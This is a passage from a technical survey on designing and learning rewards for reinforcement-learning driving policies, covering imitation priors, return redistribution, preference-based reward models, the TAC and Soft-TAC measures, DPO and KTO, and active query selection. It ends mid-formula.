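A cloned policy reaches the goal at least some of the time, so it can guide the learner's exploration. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2021) used one as a prior, a default that the learner is penalized for departing from. The car had to turn left across heavy traffic without traffic lights. It received +1 for arriving, −1 for a collision and 0 on every other step.

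A human first made the turn 40 times in the simulator. The team then cloned these drives with five networks, each of which predicts a mean action and a spread around it. In situations that the demonstrations don't cover, the five tend to disagree, which widens the combined spread. Reinforcement learning then maximizes

r(s, a) − α · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_E(·|s)),

where π is the learner's policy, π_E is the cloned one and α is 0.002. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If both policies are bell curves with the same spread σ and with means μ and μ_E, it equals (μ − μ_E)²/(2σ²).

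Dividing by σ² reduces the penalty for departing from the clone where its predictions are uncertain. Suppose the learner drives 2 m/s faster than the clone's predicted speed. If the spread σ is 1 m/s, the penalty is 0.002 × 2 = 0.004 points per step, or 0.6 points over a 15-second turn of 150 steps, which is large compared with the 1 point for arriving. If the spread is 4 m/s, the penalty for the same departure is about 0.04 points over the whole turn.

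After 100,000 training steps, the policy completed 48 of 50 test turns (96%) in new traffic. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used no demonstrations, completed 78%, even with an extra reward for speed. The clone alone completed 72%. On a roundabout, the completion rates were 84% for the policy, 74% for soft actor-critic and 36% for the clone.

The prior also brought in the demonstrator's style. With 40 cautious demonstrations instead of 40 aggressive ones, the success rate was again 96%, but successful turns took an average of 19.6 seconds instead of 14.3. The reward was identical, so the difference came from the demonstrations. This is useful if the demonstrator drives as passengers would like, but the penalty is permanent and isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. A poor prior can also reduce success. With only 10 demonstrations,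 the success rate on the roundabout fell to 60%, below the 74% that soft actor-critic reached with none. Huang and colleagues also recorded decisions about target speed and lane, which ordinary traffic recordings don't include.

The prior need not come from a human. Han and Yilmaz (2022), in *Learning to Drive Using Sparse Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, took theirs from CARLA's hand-written autopilot. Here "sparse" describes the advice, which comes about every five metres. The reward is fairly dense, with a small deduction on any step where the car is too far from its planned position or angle, plus 20 points for finishing the route. The method blends the two policies' actions. If the learner proposes μ_π with spread σ_π and the autopilot proposes μ_ψ with spread σ_ψ, the car aims for

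μ = (μ_π σ_ψ² + μ_ψ σ_π²) / (σ_π² + σ_ψ²),

so the more confident policy has more influence.

The blended policy completed all four routes, while three reinforcement learning baselines with the same amount of training never completed more than 13% of a route. However, the autopilot's occasional advice also completed every route by itself. Because the blend still uses this advice after training, the fair comparison is with the advice alone, and the blend earned about 16% more total reward. One of the failed baselines used a KL penalty much like the one that worked for the left turn, which suggests that the training was too short for methods that must learn to drive unaided.

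### Guidance for the actions the car didn't take

A collision shows that an action was bad, but not which action would have been better. If a car chooses 8 m/s and hits the vehicle in front, an ordinary update makes 8 m/s less likely but contains no information about 6 or 10 m/s. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that information through auxiliary objectives, which are extra training targets used alongside the reward.

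The team trained the policy in reconstructions of real streets. 3D Gaussian splatting turns recorded camera images into a cloud of soft coloured blobs, which a computer can render from positions where the recording car never was. From 2,000 hours of human driving, the team chose 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision, using 3,968 for training and 337 for testing. A policy trained to imitate the human drivers drove in these scenes. The drive ended with a negative reward if the car hit a moving or stationary object, strayed too far from the human's path or pointed too far from the human's heading.

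The learning algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy. The auxiliary objectives let one update shift probability across the whole range of actions in a particular direction. A collision ahead shifts probability from all faster actions to all slower ones, and a collision behind does the opposite. An obstacle on the left shifts probability towards steering right, and drifting off the human's path shifts it towards steering back. Training also included one step of cloning for every four of reinforcement learning, to keep the driving human-like.

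| Training after the initial cloning | Collision ratio | Test scenes with a collision, of 337 |
|---|---|---|
| More cloning only | 0.229 | 77 |
| PPO without auxiliary objectives | 0.249 | 84 |
| Auxiliary objectives without PPO | 0.187 | 63 |
| Both | 0.089 | 30 |

Without the auxiliary objectives, reinforcement learning did no better than cloning, so these objectives account for much of the result. Leaving out any one of the four raised the ratio to between 0.128 and 0.169. Removing the objective for stationary obstacles led to more collisions with moving obstacles than removing the objective for moving ones did, so some of the differences between objectives are probably noise.

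The directions are mostly sensible rules of thumb. Gao and colleagues credit collisions with moving objects only to the choice of speed, and the other three events only to steering, so a policy trained this way gets no direct credit for swerving around a car that pulls out. The penalties for leaving the human's path also bring back guidance that a pure outcome reward avoids. The other road users replay their recorded movements whatever the car does, so a policy can't learn that edging forward makes others yield, and a replayed car may run into the policy's car from behind if the policy brakes sensibly.

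### Dividing the score among the steps

The drive's final score can also be paid out in instalments. If a drive of T steps earns G at the end and nothing before, return redistribution replaces this with rewards r′₁, …, r′_T that satisfy

r′₁ + r′₂ + … + r′_T = G

for every drive. Without discounting, each drive keeps its return, so each policy keeps its expected return and the best policy stays the best. This holds however badly one divides the score. A good division makes learning faster, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues worked out the ideal one: each step's expected reward is the change in expected return,

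r′_t = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

with the first step receiving Q(s₁, a₁). Everything between the first and last terms cancels, as it does in potential-based shaping. Unlike shaping, redistribution removes the original reward at the end instead of adding to it.

Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for crashing. It sets off with an 80% chance of success, pulls into a tight gap that lowers the chance to 50%, clears the junction, which raises it to 95%, and arrives. The ideal division gives 0.8 at the start and then rewards each step by the change in the chance of success, so the rewards are 0.8, −0.3, 0.45 and 0.05, which add up to 1. If the car crashes after entering the gap, they are 0.8, −0.3 and −0.5, which add up to 0. The reward for entering the gap is −0.3 in both drives, and it comes as soon as the car does it, even though one of the drives ended well. With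 this division, the rewards still to come always average zero, so the learner can judge an action by its immediate reward without passing later rewards back to earlier actions.

Because Q isn't known in advance, RUDDER trains a network on finished drives to predict the final return at every step, then uses the differences between successive predictions as rewards. There are simpler ways to divide the score. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) describes one in which each state and action receives the average return of all the trajectories that contain it. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes another, which fits a reward for each step so that the sum matches the return. In driving, this second method could fit the data perfectly and still be useless, because the last camera image shows whether the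 car has arrived or crashed, so the model can assign the whole score to the final step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe this as later states explaining away the actions that caused the reward.

Redistributing the final reward across the steps of a drive does not help if every drive fails, because a predictor trained only on zeros will predict zero. Redistribution therefore speeds up credit assignment once some drives succeed, but easier goals or demonstrations are needed for the first successes.

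Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a division that costs almost nothing to compute. Their setting is language models, where a reward model learned from human comparisons reads a finished answer and gives it one score. Such a model is a transformer, a network that computes attention weights, which determine how much each token (a word or part of one) contributes to the next layer's calculation. The method takes the weights from the last layer at the point where the model produces its score, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescales them to add up to 1. Token i then receives

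β · αᵢ · r,

where αᵢ is its weight, r is the score and β is a number between 0 and 1. The last token also receives the undivided remainder, (1 − β) · r. With β = 1, a score of 6 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, three tokens would get 3, 1.8 and 1.2 points. The total is still 6, so the best policy doesn't change.

When the team trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, this method matched standard training's best result in fewer than half as many steps. Splitting the score evenly did worse than standard training on that task. On dialogue, the average rewards were 5.78 for standard training, 6.44 for an even split and 6.55 for attention weights, so the even split achieved most of the gain. On summaries, the three performed about equally. The most important result for a drive of a thousand steps is that standard training became unstable as answers grew longer, while every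 method that gave rewards along the way remained stable.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that because attention weights are never negative, every part of an answer gets a reward of the same sign. If a drive with a well-chosen gap and a jerky exit scored positively overall, the jerk would also get a positive reward, perhaps a large one if it had a high attention weight. Differences between predictions don't have this flaw, because they are negative when the prediction falls.

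Tests of redistribution in driving are hard to find, and the closest work uses simulated robots. Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, held back all reward until the end of each trial in eight tasks, five of them with simulated robots that hop, walk, run, swim or balance. They trained a transformer to predict the total reward, then isolated each step's contribution by blanking out the attention to all other steps. When the transformer was trained on data from another agent's training, its step-by-step rewards worked nearly as well as the true immediate ones in 10 of 13 combinations of task and algorithm. When it was trained on data from random actions, its rewards beat the delayed reward in seven combinations, about matched it in four and did worse in two.

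Their rewards don't have to add up to the true total, so they lack RUDDER's guarantee. Holmes and Chi explain that if the model assigns a positive reward to an intermediate state, the agent can return to that state forever, like the car that drives in circles. Results also varied for no obvious reason. The method worked well on a two-legged walker but poorly on a running robot whose states and actions have the same number of dimensions as the walker's. A team would therefore have to test the method on its own driving policy to find out whether it works there.

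### One score for several seconds of driving

Recent driving work has mostly kept a single score for the whole drive and reduced the number of decisions that share it. *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated drive of 10 to 20 seconds a single reward for safety or for progress. One network, trained by cloning, proposes several paths, and a second network picks one. The car follows that path for a fixed number of steps before the second network picks again. Only the steps at which it picks a path receive credit, so the score is not spread over a long series of small changes of plan.

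The training compares drives from the same starting point. If drive i has reward r_i, each of its choices receives

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation),

with both statistics taken over the group. A choice thus gains or loses probability according to whether its drive did better than the alternatives. If all the drives in a scene score about the same, the comparison carries no information and the team discards the scene.

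On 512 risky test clips, RAD-2 had a collision rate of 0.234, against 0.533 for the cloned planner it started from. The difference between RAD-2 and the earlier system, RAD, was much smaller. In reconstructed street scenes like those used for RAD, their rates were 0.250 and 0.281. Gao and colleagues also tested the policy in a real car and report that it felt safer and smoother in city traffic.

Even this single score reflects design choices. The safety reward depends only on the most dangerous moment of the drive, so making the rest of the drive safer doesn't increase it. The progress reward is highest when the car covers 105 to 110% of the distance in a recorded human drive. The Twizy's policy began with random parameters in 2018, whereas RAD-2 learned to copy about 50,000 hours of human driving before it received any reward.

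## Learning a reward from comparisons between drives

RAD-2's designers still had to decide how far the car should travel and which moment of a drive sets its safety score. They could instead have shown people pairs of drives, asked which they preferred, and fitted a reward model to the answers. A learned reward can be used to train a policy in the same way as a hand-written one.

People compare drives more reliably than they score them because they can compare two drives without needing a consistent scale. A passenger who gives the first drive of the day seven out of ten may give an equally good one five after seeing several better drives. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots.

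Comparisons can work better than scores even when the scores are exact. In one test, a program with access to the true reward supplied either the exact total for each clip or only which of two clips had the higher total. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied too widely for a network to predict easily. On Atari video games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

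Some researchers therefore collect scores and convert them into comparisons. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) does this with scores that people give live. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) turns one person's 159 ratings of a simulated robot arm into 11,181 comparisons, though these contain no more information than the ratings.

### From choices to a reward

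Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The reward model predicts a reward for every step, and adding these up gives a predicted return for each clip, R₁ and R₂. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

This is the Elo formula in other units, with one point of return worth about 174 Elo points. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

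loss = −[μ ln P + (1 − μ) ln(1 − P)],

where μ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and ½ if they called them equal.

Suppose the predicted returns are 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second. The model then gives the first clip a 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, chance of being preferred. If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and the update widens the gap between the two returns. If they choose the second, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and the update narrows the gap and is nearly three times as strong.

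Every step in a clip gets the same training signal, so if people prefer a clip of a turn with a well-chosen gap and a jerky exit, the predicted reward rises for both the gap choice and the exit. Only other comparisons, in which the two occur separately, can show which one people liked. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons determine the order of clips but not the reward for each step. Its method also asks people for their reasons and trains the reward model to predict those reasons.

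The labels also can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step, because it raises the returns of two equally long clips by the same amount and leaves P unchanged. But the constant can change which policy is best if some drives end sooner than others. If the true reward is −1 per second until arrival, adding 2 makes it +1 per second, and the car does best by never arriving. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that this problem ruined learning in small grid worlds unless they added a workaround. Christiano and colleagues avoided it by removing early endings from their tasks and rescaling the learned rewards to average zero.

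### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled this approach up to deep reinforcement learning. Their method runs three processes side by side. The policy acts in a simulator and learns from the predicted reward. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's recent trajectories and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model, an average of several networks, trains on all the answers so far. The team mostly showed pairs on which these networks disagreed, to try to reduce the number of labels needed.

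Contractors, given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, took three to five seconds per comparison. The team used 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours of work. People judged less than 1% of what the policy did. The results nearly matched those of reinforcement learning with the true reward on the robot tasks but were mixed on the games.

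One of the games was Enduro, in which the player must overtake other cars. A standard algorithm trained on the real score did poorly, because a policy that acts at random rarely passes another car. Comparisons from a program that consulted the score had the same weakness. Human labellers, however, tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on their answers beat the one trained on the real score. Their preferences worked as reward shaping and compensated for the sparse reward, though this result comes from a single run.

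The researchers then taught a policy to drive alongside other cars in Enduro, a behaviour the game does not score. After they had made about 1,300 comparisons themselves, the car stayed almost exactly level with others for a substantial part of the game, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

People have to keep labelling new clips as the policy changes. When the team collected labels only at the start of training, a policy for the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. A driving reward fitted only to a beginner's clips would likewise lack judgements about the situations a better driver reaches.

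### Do people add up rewards?

The Bradley–Terry model, as Christiano and colleagues used it, assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward within it. Knox and colleagues give a driving counterexample. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the first has the higher total reward, yet most people would prefer the second.

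Their alternative is regret, the amount by which each action falls short of the best one available. If V*(s) is the return to expect from state s with the best possible driving, and Q*(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a first, then

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)],

and the probability of preferring the first clip is 1/(1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁))). If chance plays no part in what happens, the values of the states in between cancel, which leaves

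regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end)].

Suppose the first car starts in a safe position worth 10 points, gains 2 and ends in front of the wall in a position worth −50. Its regret is 10 − (2 − 50) = 58. The second car starts in a position worth 3 points, loses 5 for the scrape and ends in a safe position worth 8. Its regret is 3 − (−5 + 8) = 0, because nobody could have driven better from there. The first clip is 7 points better on summed reward but 58 points worse on regret.

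Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van on a grid. These people had been taught the true rewards as dollar amounts, such as 50 dollars for reaching the destination. Always guessing 50% gives an average loss of 0.69. The summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively. The regret model describes people better, but neither model predicts single choices well. With about 180 labels or more, rewards learned under either model always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 labels, rewards learned under the regret model did so more often.

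The regret model assumes that labellers recognize the best driving. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that people may not know the best policy. In their model, people add the rewards in the clip to the return they expect if the policy they are watching continues. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a similar sum. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that people imagine how an unfinished clip will continue, and that their preference can reverse if they expect it to end badly. All three accounts are consistent with the behaviour of the Enduro labellers, who favoured cars that were about to overtake.

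The accounts treat luck differently. If a car pulls out of a blind junction and happens to meet nobody, the decision was bad but the outcome was fine. A regret model counts this against the car, while a model based on where the car ended up doesn't. People can probably judge in either way, and researchers can influence which they choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to do this: showing people the calculated regret or reward, training them to follow one model, and changing only the wording of the question. Each method moved people's answers significantly towards at least one model, though the training didn't carry over to a new task, perhaps because it was too tiring. A driving team should therefore ask which car made the better decisions, since otherwise it will reward bad decisions that happened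 to turn out well.

The reward model should also match how people judge the drives. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm then learns the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, which is zero for the best action and negative for every other. These values identify good actions but don't measure what a drive achieved.

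### Are people's mistakes random?

In the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward between two clips grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which replaces the predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. If the reward model scores one clip 10 points higher and the person chooses the other, the loss is about 3 instead of 10, which reduces the effect of accidental answers on training.

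*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, uses simulated teachers with a wider range of faults. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) lists short-sighted judgement, mistakes and calling similar clips equal among these faults. *B-Pref* warns that reward learning can suffer if the algorithm doesn't know what kind of bias a teacher has.

Some apparent mistakes are systematic. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots with the true return displayed above each clip. In some pairs, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Collecting more labels would only reinforce that preference in a reward model. The choice is an error in a benchmark with a known reward, but a passenger who dislikes a clumsy-looking manoeuvre may be expressing a preference the reward should capture.

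Perfect agreement is also a problem. Nearly everyone prefers arriving to staying parked, and staying parked to crashing. If they always choose this way, their labels fit a crash penalty of 200 points as well as one of 10 million. Knox and colleagues proved that error-free comparisons of summed reward can fail to identify the best policy, because the sizes of the differences in reward affect only how often people choose the drive with the lower reward. Comparisons between single drives therefore don't settle how much risk a car should take, which is also where the hand-written rewards failed worst.

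Comparisons between drives can even favour the more dangerous policy. Suppose a hasty policy saves a few seconds on 999 trips out of 1,000 and crashes on the other, while a cautious one never crashes. Someone who compares one trip from each and judges only by the outcome will choose the hasty policy 99.9% of the time. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, construct a small problem where the worse action wins most single comparisons because the better one yields a very large reward, but only rarely. They solve it by comparing batches of trajectories. But if a policy crashes once in 100,000 trips, nobody could watch a large enough batch. A labeller who judges decisions could still reject the hasty policy after seeing it pull into one tight gap.

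### How long should a clip be?

Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. One to two seconds was a good compromise for their tasks, but at 50 km/h a car covers only 28 metres in two seconds. The left turn that Isele and colleagues studied took more than five seconds on average, so a two-second clip of a waiting car wouldn't show whether the driver was patient or had missed a safe gap.

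Assmus and colleagues point out that people would struggle to compare drives that last for hours, and that many short comparisons provide more information than a few long ones of the same total length. Their analysis and a small experiment both suggest that clips can be too short as well as too long.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories, partly to avoid relying on a faulty model of how people judge segments. This helps because, as Knox and colleagues show, regret and summed reward predict the same choices when two drives start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. For driving, a sensible unit is probably one complete manoeuvre, such as a left turn from the stop line to the far side, which a simulator can replay from the same starting point. To find manoeuvres worth labelling, *Learning Personalized Driving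 Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses records of takeovers.

### Measuring how well a reward agrees with people

Comparisons can also test a reward that someone has already written. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Sony's system for generating racing rewards used to discard bad candidates, counts how often a reward and a person rank the same two drives in the same order:

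TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgment. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, which introduced the coefficient, gives a driving example. A reward gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that arrives on 90% of trips and crashes on the rest averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. These four options form six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches the person's on the other five, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

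The example includes a policy's average over many trips, which gives information about risk that single drives lack. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect TAC, as long as the drives in each pair start from the same range of situations. But TAC gives every disagreement the same weight, so a score of 0.67 seems good even though the one disagreement is about whether a car with a 10% chance of crashing should set off.

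In a first study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners were asked to pick the better of two rewards for the grid world with food and water. They chose correctly 65% of the time from the rewards alone and 93% of the time when they also saw the TAC scores. Muslimani and colleagues then gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting all eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of clips to define good landings. Every participant could see the returns their weights gave the clips, and six of the 11 also saw the TAC score.

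Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with TAC and 20% of the time in the group without it. Participants with TAC also rated their workload about 30% lower, although they still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group. The difference in landings only just reached statistical significance, and the 20% comes from one person, whose policy succeeded 99% of the time while the other four policies never landed on the pad. TAC didn't reliably predict success, since one reward with a score of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad and another with 0.62 always did.

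### Training a reward to agree

Since tuning weights by hand remained slow, Muslimani and colleagues turned TAC into a loss function. TAC itself can't serve as one because it changes in jumps, whenever a pair switches order. Soft-TAC replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

Soft-TAC = average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)), loss = 1 − Soft-TAC,

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two drives, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how steep the curve is. With returns of 3 and 2 and α = 1, the loss is 0.24 if the person agrees and 1.76 if not.

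Soft-TAC's loss never exceeds 2. If the model scores the wrong drive 10 points higher, the gradient of cross-entropy is still large, while Soft-TAC's is almost zero. Labels that strongly conflict with the model's rewards therefore have little effect on training with Soft-TAC. This helps if those labels are mistakes, but it could hurt if one of them is the first to reflect a hazard that the model has missed. Muslimani and colleagues proved that Soft-TAC finds the same best reward with noisy labels as with clean ones, as long as each label is more likely right than wrong and some reward fits all the clean labels. The proof applies as α grows without limit, whereas the experiments used α = 1.

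In Lunar Lander, policies trained on rewards learned with the Soft-TAC loss landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Policies trained on the simulator's own reward landed there 100% of the time. On a simulated hopping robot, policies trained on either learned reward earned less than half the return of policies trained on the true reward.

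The clearest gains came in Gran Turismo 7, with policies that had to drive any of 552 cars on the Sarthe circuit. The reward for fast driving had only one learned weight, for progress along the track. It was learned from 1,429 comparisons based on recorded lap times, so no human judgement was involved.

| Reward | Weight for progress | Average lap time | Unfinished laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |
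| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| The game's default reward | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |

With cross-entropy, the pairs the model got wrong pushed the weight down about as strongly as the other pairs pushed it up, so the weight stopped growing. With Soft-TAC, the wrong pairs had little effect.

For driving style, experts watched 79 races and ranked them from aggressive to timid, which gave 118 comparisons. The team used these to learn one weight for overtaking and one for collisions. The aggressive Soft-TAC reward had almost no penalty for collisions and a weight of 2.7 for overtaking, compared with 0.5 in the default reward. Its policies hit other cars and left the track more often than policies trained on the default, but they didn't attempt significantly more overtakes or finish higher. The timid reward had zero weight on overtaking and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4.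 Its policies had fewer collisions, left the track less and finished further back. They also seemed more cautious than policies trained with cross-entropy, though those differences weren't statistically significant. The 118 comparisons were enough to produce recognizably different driving, but the team had already chosen the two features that mattered.

### Training without a reward model

A reward model is one more network to train, and it can be wrong about drives unlike those that people have labelled. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the aim of maximizing reward minus a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy π_ref, such as a cloned one. The best policy π for this aim satisfies

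R(τ) = β ln(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) + constant,

where τ is a planned path, β is the strength of the penalty and the constant is the same for every path in a given scene. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model makes the constant cancel and leaves a loss that contains only the two policies. Suppose training has doubled the probability of one path and halved that of another. With β = 0.5, the difference in implied reward is 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% chance that a person prefers the first path.

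DPO suits a planner that proposes several paths for one scene, because choosing a path resembles choosing an answer to a question. It suits a long drive less well. Assmus and colleagues explain that DPO needs comparisons of complete trajectories from the same starting state, in a world where the same action always has the same result. In traffic, the same action can have different results, depending for example on whether an oncoming driver brakes.

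Contrastive preference learning does not require complete trajectories, and can compare short clips that start in different places. Hejna and colleagues derived it from the regret model in 2023, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe. It treats the log probability a policy gives an action as a measure of how good the action is. The loss favours policies that make the actions in the preferred clip more probable than those in the other. The algorithm never has to compute V* or Q*.

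SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, also handles short clips and allows for chance. Several people judge each pair of clips. If a share p of them prefers the first clip, the estimated difference in return is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 1 when p is 73%. A PPO-style update then makes the actions in the better clip more likely. SP3O beat other direct methods in most tests on simulated robots and a language model, but each comparison is more expensive because it needs several judgements.

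Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from paths individually labeled desirable or undesirable, rather than from pairs. Training raises or lowers each path's probability relative to a reference policy, depending on its label. This suits driving records in which someone has marked single drives as good or bad. But these labels can mislead if they come from comparisons. Muslimani and colleagues criticize methods that turn comparisons into separate wins and losses, since a drive may have won only because the other drive was worse.

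*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies KTO, which skips the learned reward model, to a driving planner that has already learned from expert demonstrations and rule-based scores. According to the paper, preference training alone tends to be unstable and to drift, so the method still uses a reward for every candidate path, calculated from the rule-based scores.

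Direct training also makes it harder to check and reuse what was learned from the labels. Before any car has driven with the aggressive Gran Turismo reward, a reader can see that it barely penalizes collisions. Even an opaque reward model can be given the test with a crash and a parked car. A DPO policy implies a reward, β ln(π/π_ref), but for a crash that neither the policy nor its reference would plan, this depends on the ratio of two tiny, unreliable probabilities. A separate reward can also score new, unlabelled drives. Muslimani and colleagues collected comparisons for only 19 cars, then used the learned rewards to train policies for all 552.

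## Getting by with fewer human labels

Comparisons take up people's limited time, whether or not they are used to train a separate reward model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described the general problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In driving, this means that every drive has a true reward, but the learner sees it on only a small fraction of drives and must still do well on all of them.

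When the instructor watches only 50 of 250,000 practice turns, the simplest approach is to learn from those 50 and discard the rest. Amodei and colleagues treat this as the baseline to beat and expect it to be very slow. But a learner can also use the unwatched turns to study how traffic moves, which requires no reward. It can then train a model on the 50 labelled turns to estimate rewards for the rest, provided it gives these estimates less weight than real labels. The model may find proxies that are easy to measure, such as hard braking, which might predict a low rating from a passenger. But it also has to learn when a proxy fails, since a passenger will forgive hard braking for a child in the road.

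As a simple test, they proposed revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at an easy task, such as balancing a pole, and checking whether the learner improves nearly as fast as when it sees every reward. They were more interested in an active version, in which the learner chooses which rewards to see. Most later work studies this version, with comparisons in place of rewards.

### Pairs that divide an ensemble

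Christiano and colleagues mostly showed people pairs of clips on which several reward networks disagreed. Suppose three networks give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning. They can't all be right, so a label will correct at least one of them. If all three give 50%, the clips may be equally good, and a label would add little. Entropy, another common rule for choosing pairs, measures only how close the average prediction is to 50%, so it scores both cases the same.

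Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested these rules in *Uni-RLHF* with human labellers and a budget of 100 comparisons. To select by disagreement, they trained the networks on 20 random pairs, picked the 40 pairs on which the networks disagreed most, retrained, and picked 40 more. On a scale where an expert scores 100, a simulated hopping robot scored 63.3 with this method, 44.5 with entropy and 42.8 with random pairs. A four-legged robot in a maze scored 64.4 with disagreement and 46.9 with random pairs. These scores are averages of three runs. The hopping robot scored 87.1 with 2,000 labels, so good selection made up for only part of the missing data.

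### Questions that rule out rewards

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues took a more explicit approach in a driving simulator in 2017. Their program keeps many candidate rewards and chooses the question that should rule out the most of them whichever answer the person gives, a method called volume removal. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) describes a drive in this simulator by its distance to the other car, speed, heading and distance to the nearest lane centre. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, each candidate is one set of weights.

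A small example has three equally likely candidate reward functions. The first rewards speed, the second distance from the other car, and the third staying in the middle of the lane. In clip A, the car is fast and well centred but close to the other car. In clip B, it is slow and off centre but far away. The speed and lane candidates favour A, and the distance candidate favours B. In this example, people choose the clip their own reward favours 90% of the time.

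| Candidate | Before the question | After "A is better" | After "B is better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 33% | 47% | 9% |
| Distance from the other car | 33% | 5% | 82% |
| Middle of the lane | 33% | 47% | 9% |

After the answer "A", the next question should separate speed from lane position, for example by comparing a fast car that drifts with a slow one that doesn't. If all three candidates rank the same clip higher, the answer would leave their probabilities unchanged.

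Volume removal can score a useless question above a useful one, a flaw that Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Asking Easy Questions*. The method scores a question by how much probability the less useful answer removes. For the question above, "A" removes 10%, 90% and 10% for the three candidates, an average of 37%, and "B" removes an average of 63%, so the score is 37%. If the program instead shows the same clip twice, every candidate predicts a 50% chance of either answer. Each answer then appears to remove 50%, so the score is 50%, even though the answer can't help distinguish the candidates.

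Information gain fixes this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the person's reward:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward),

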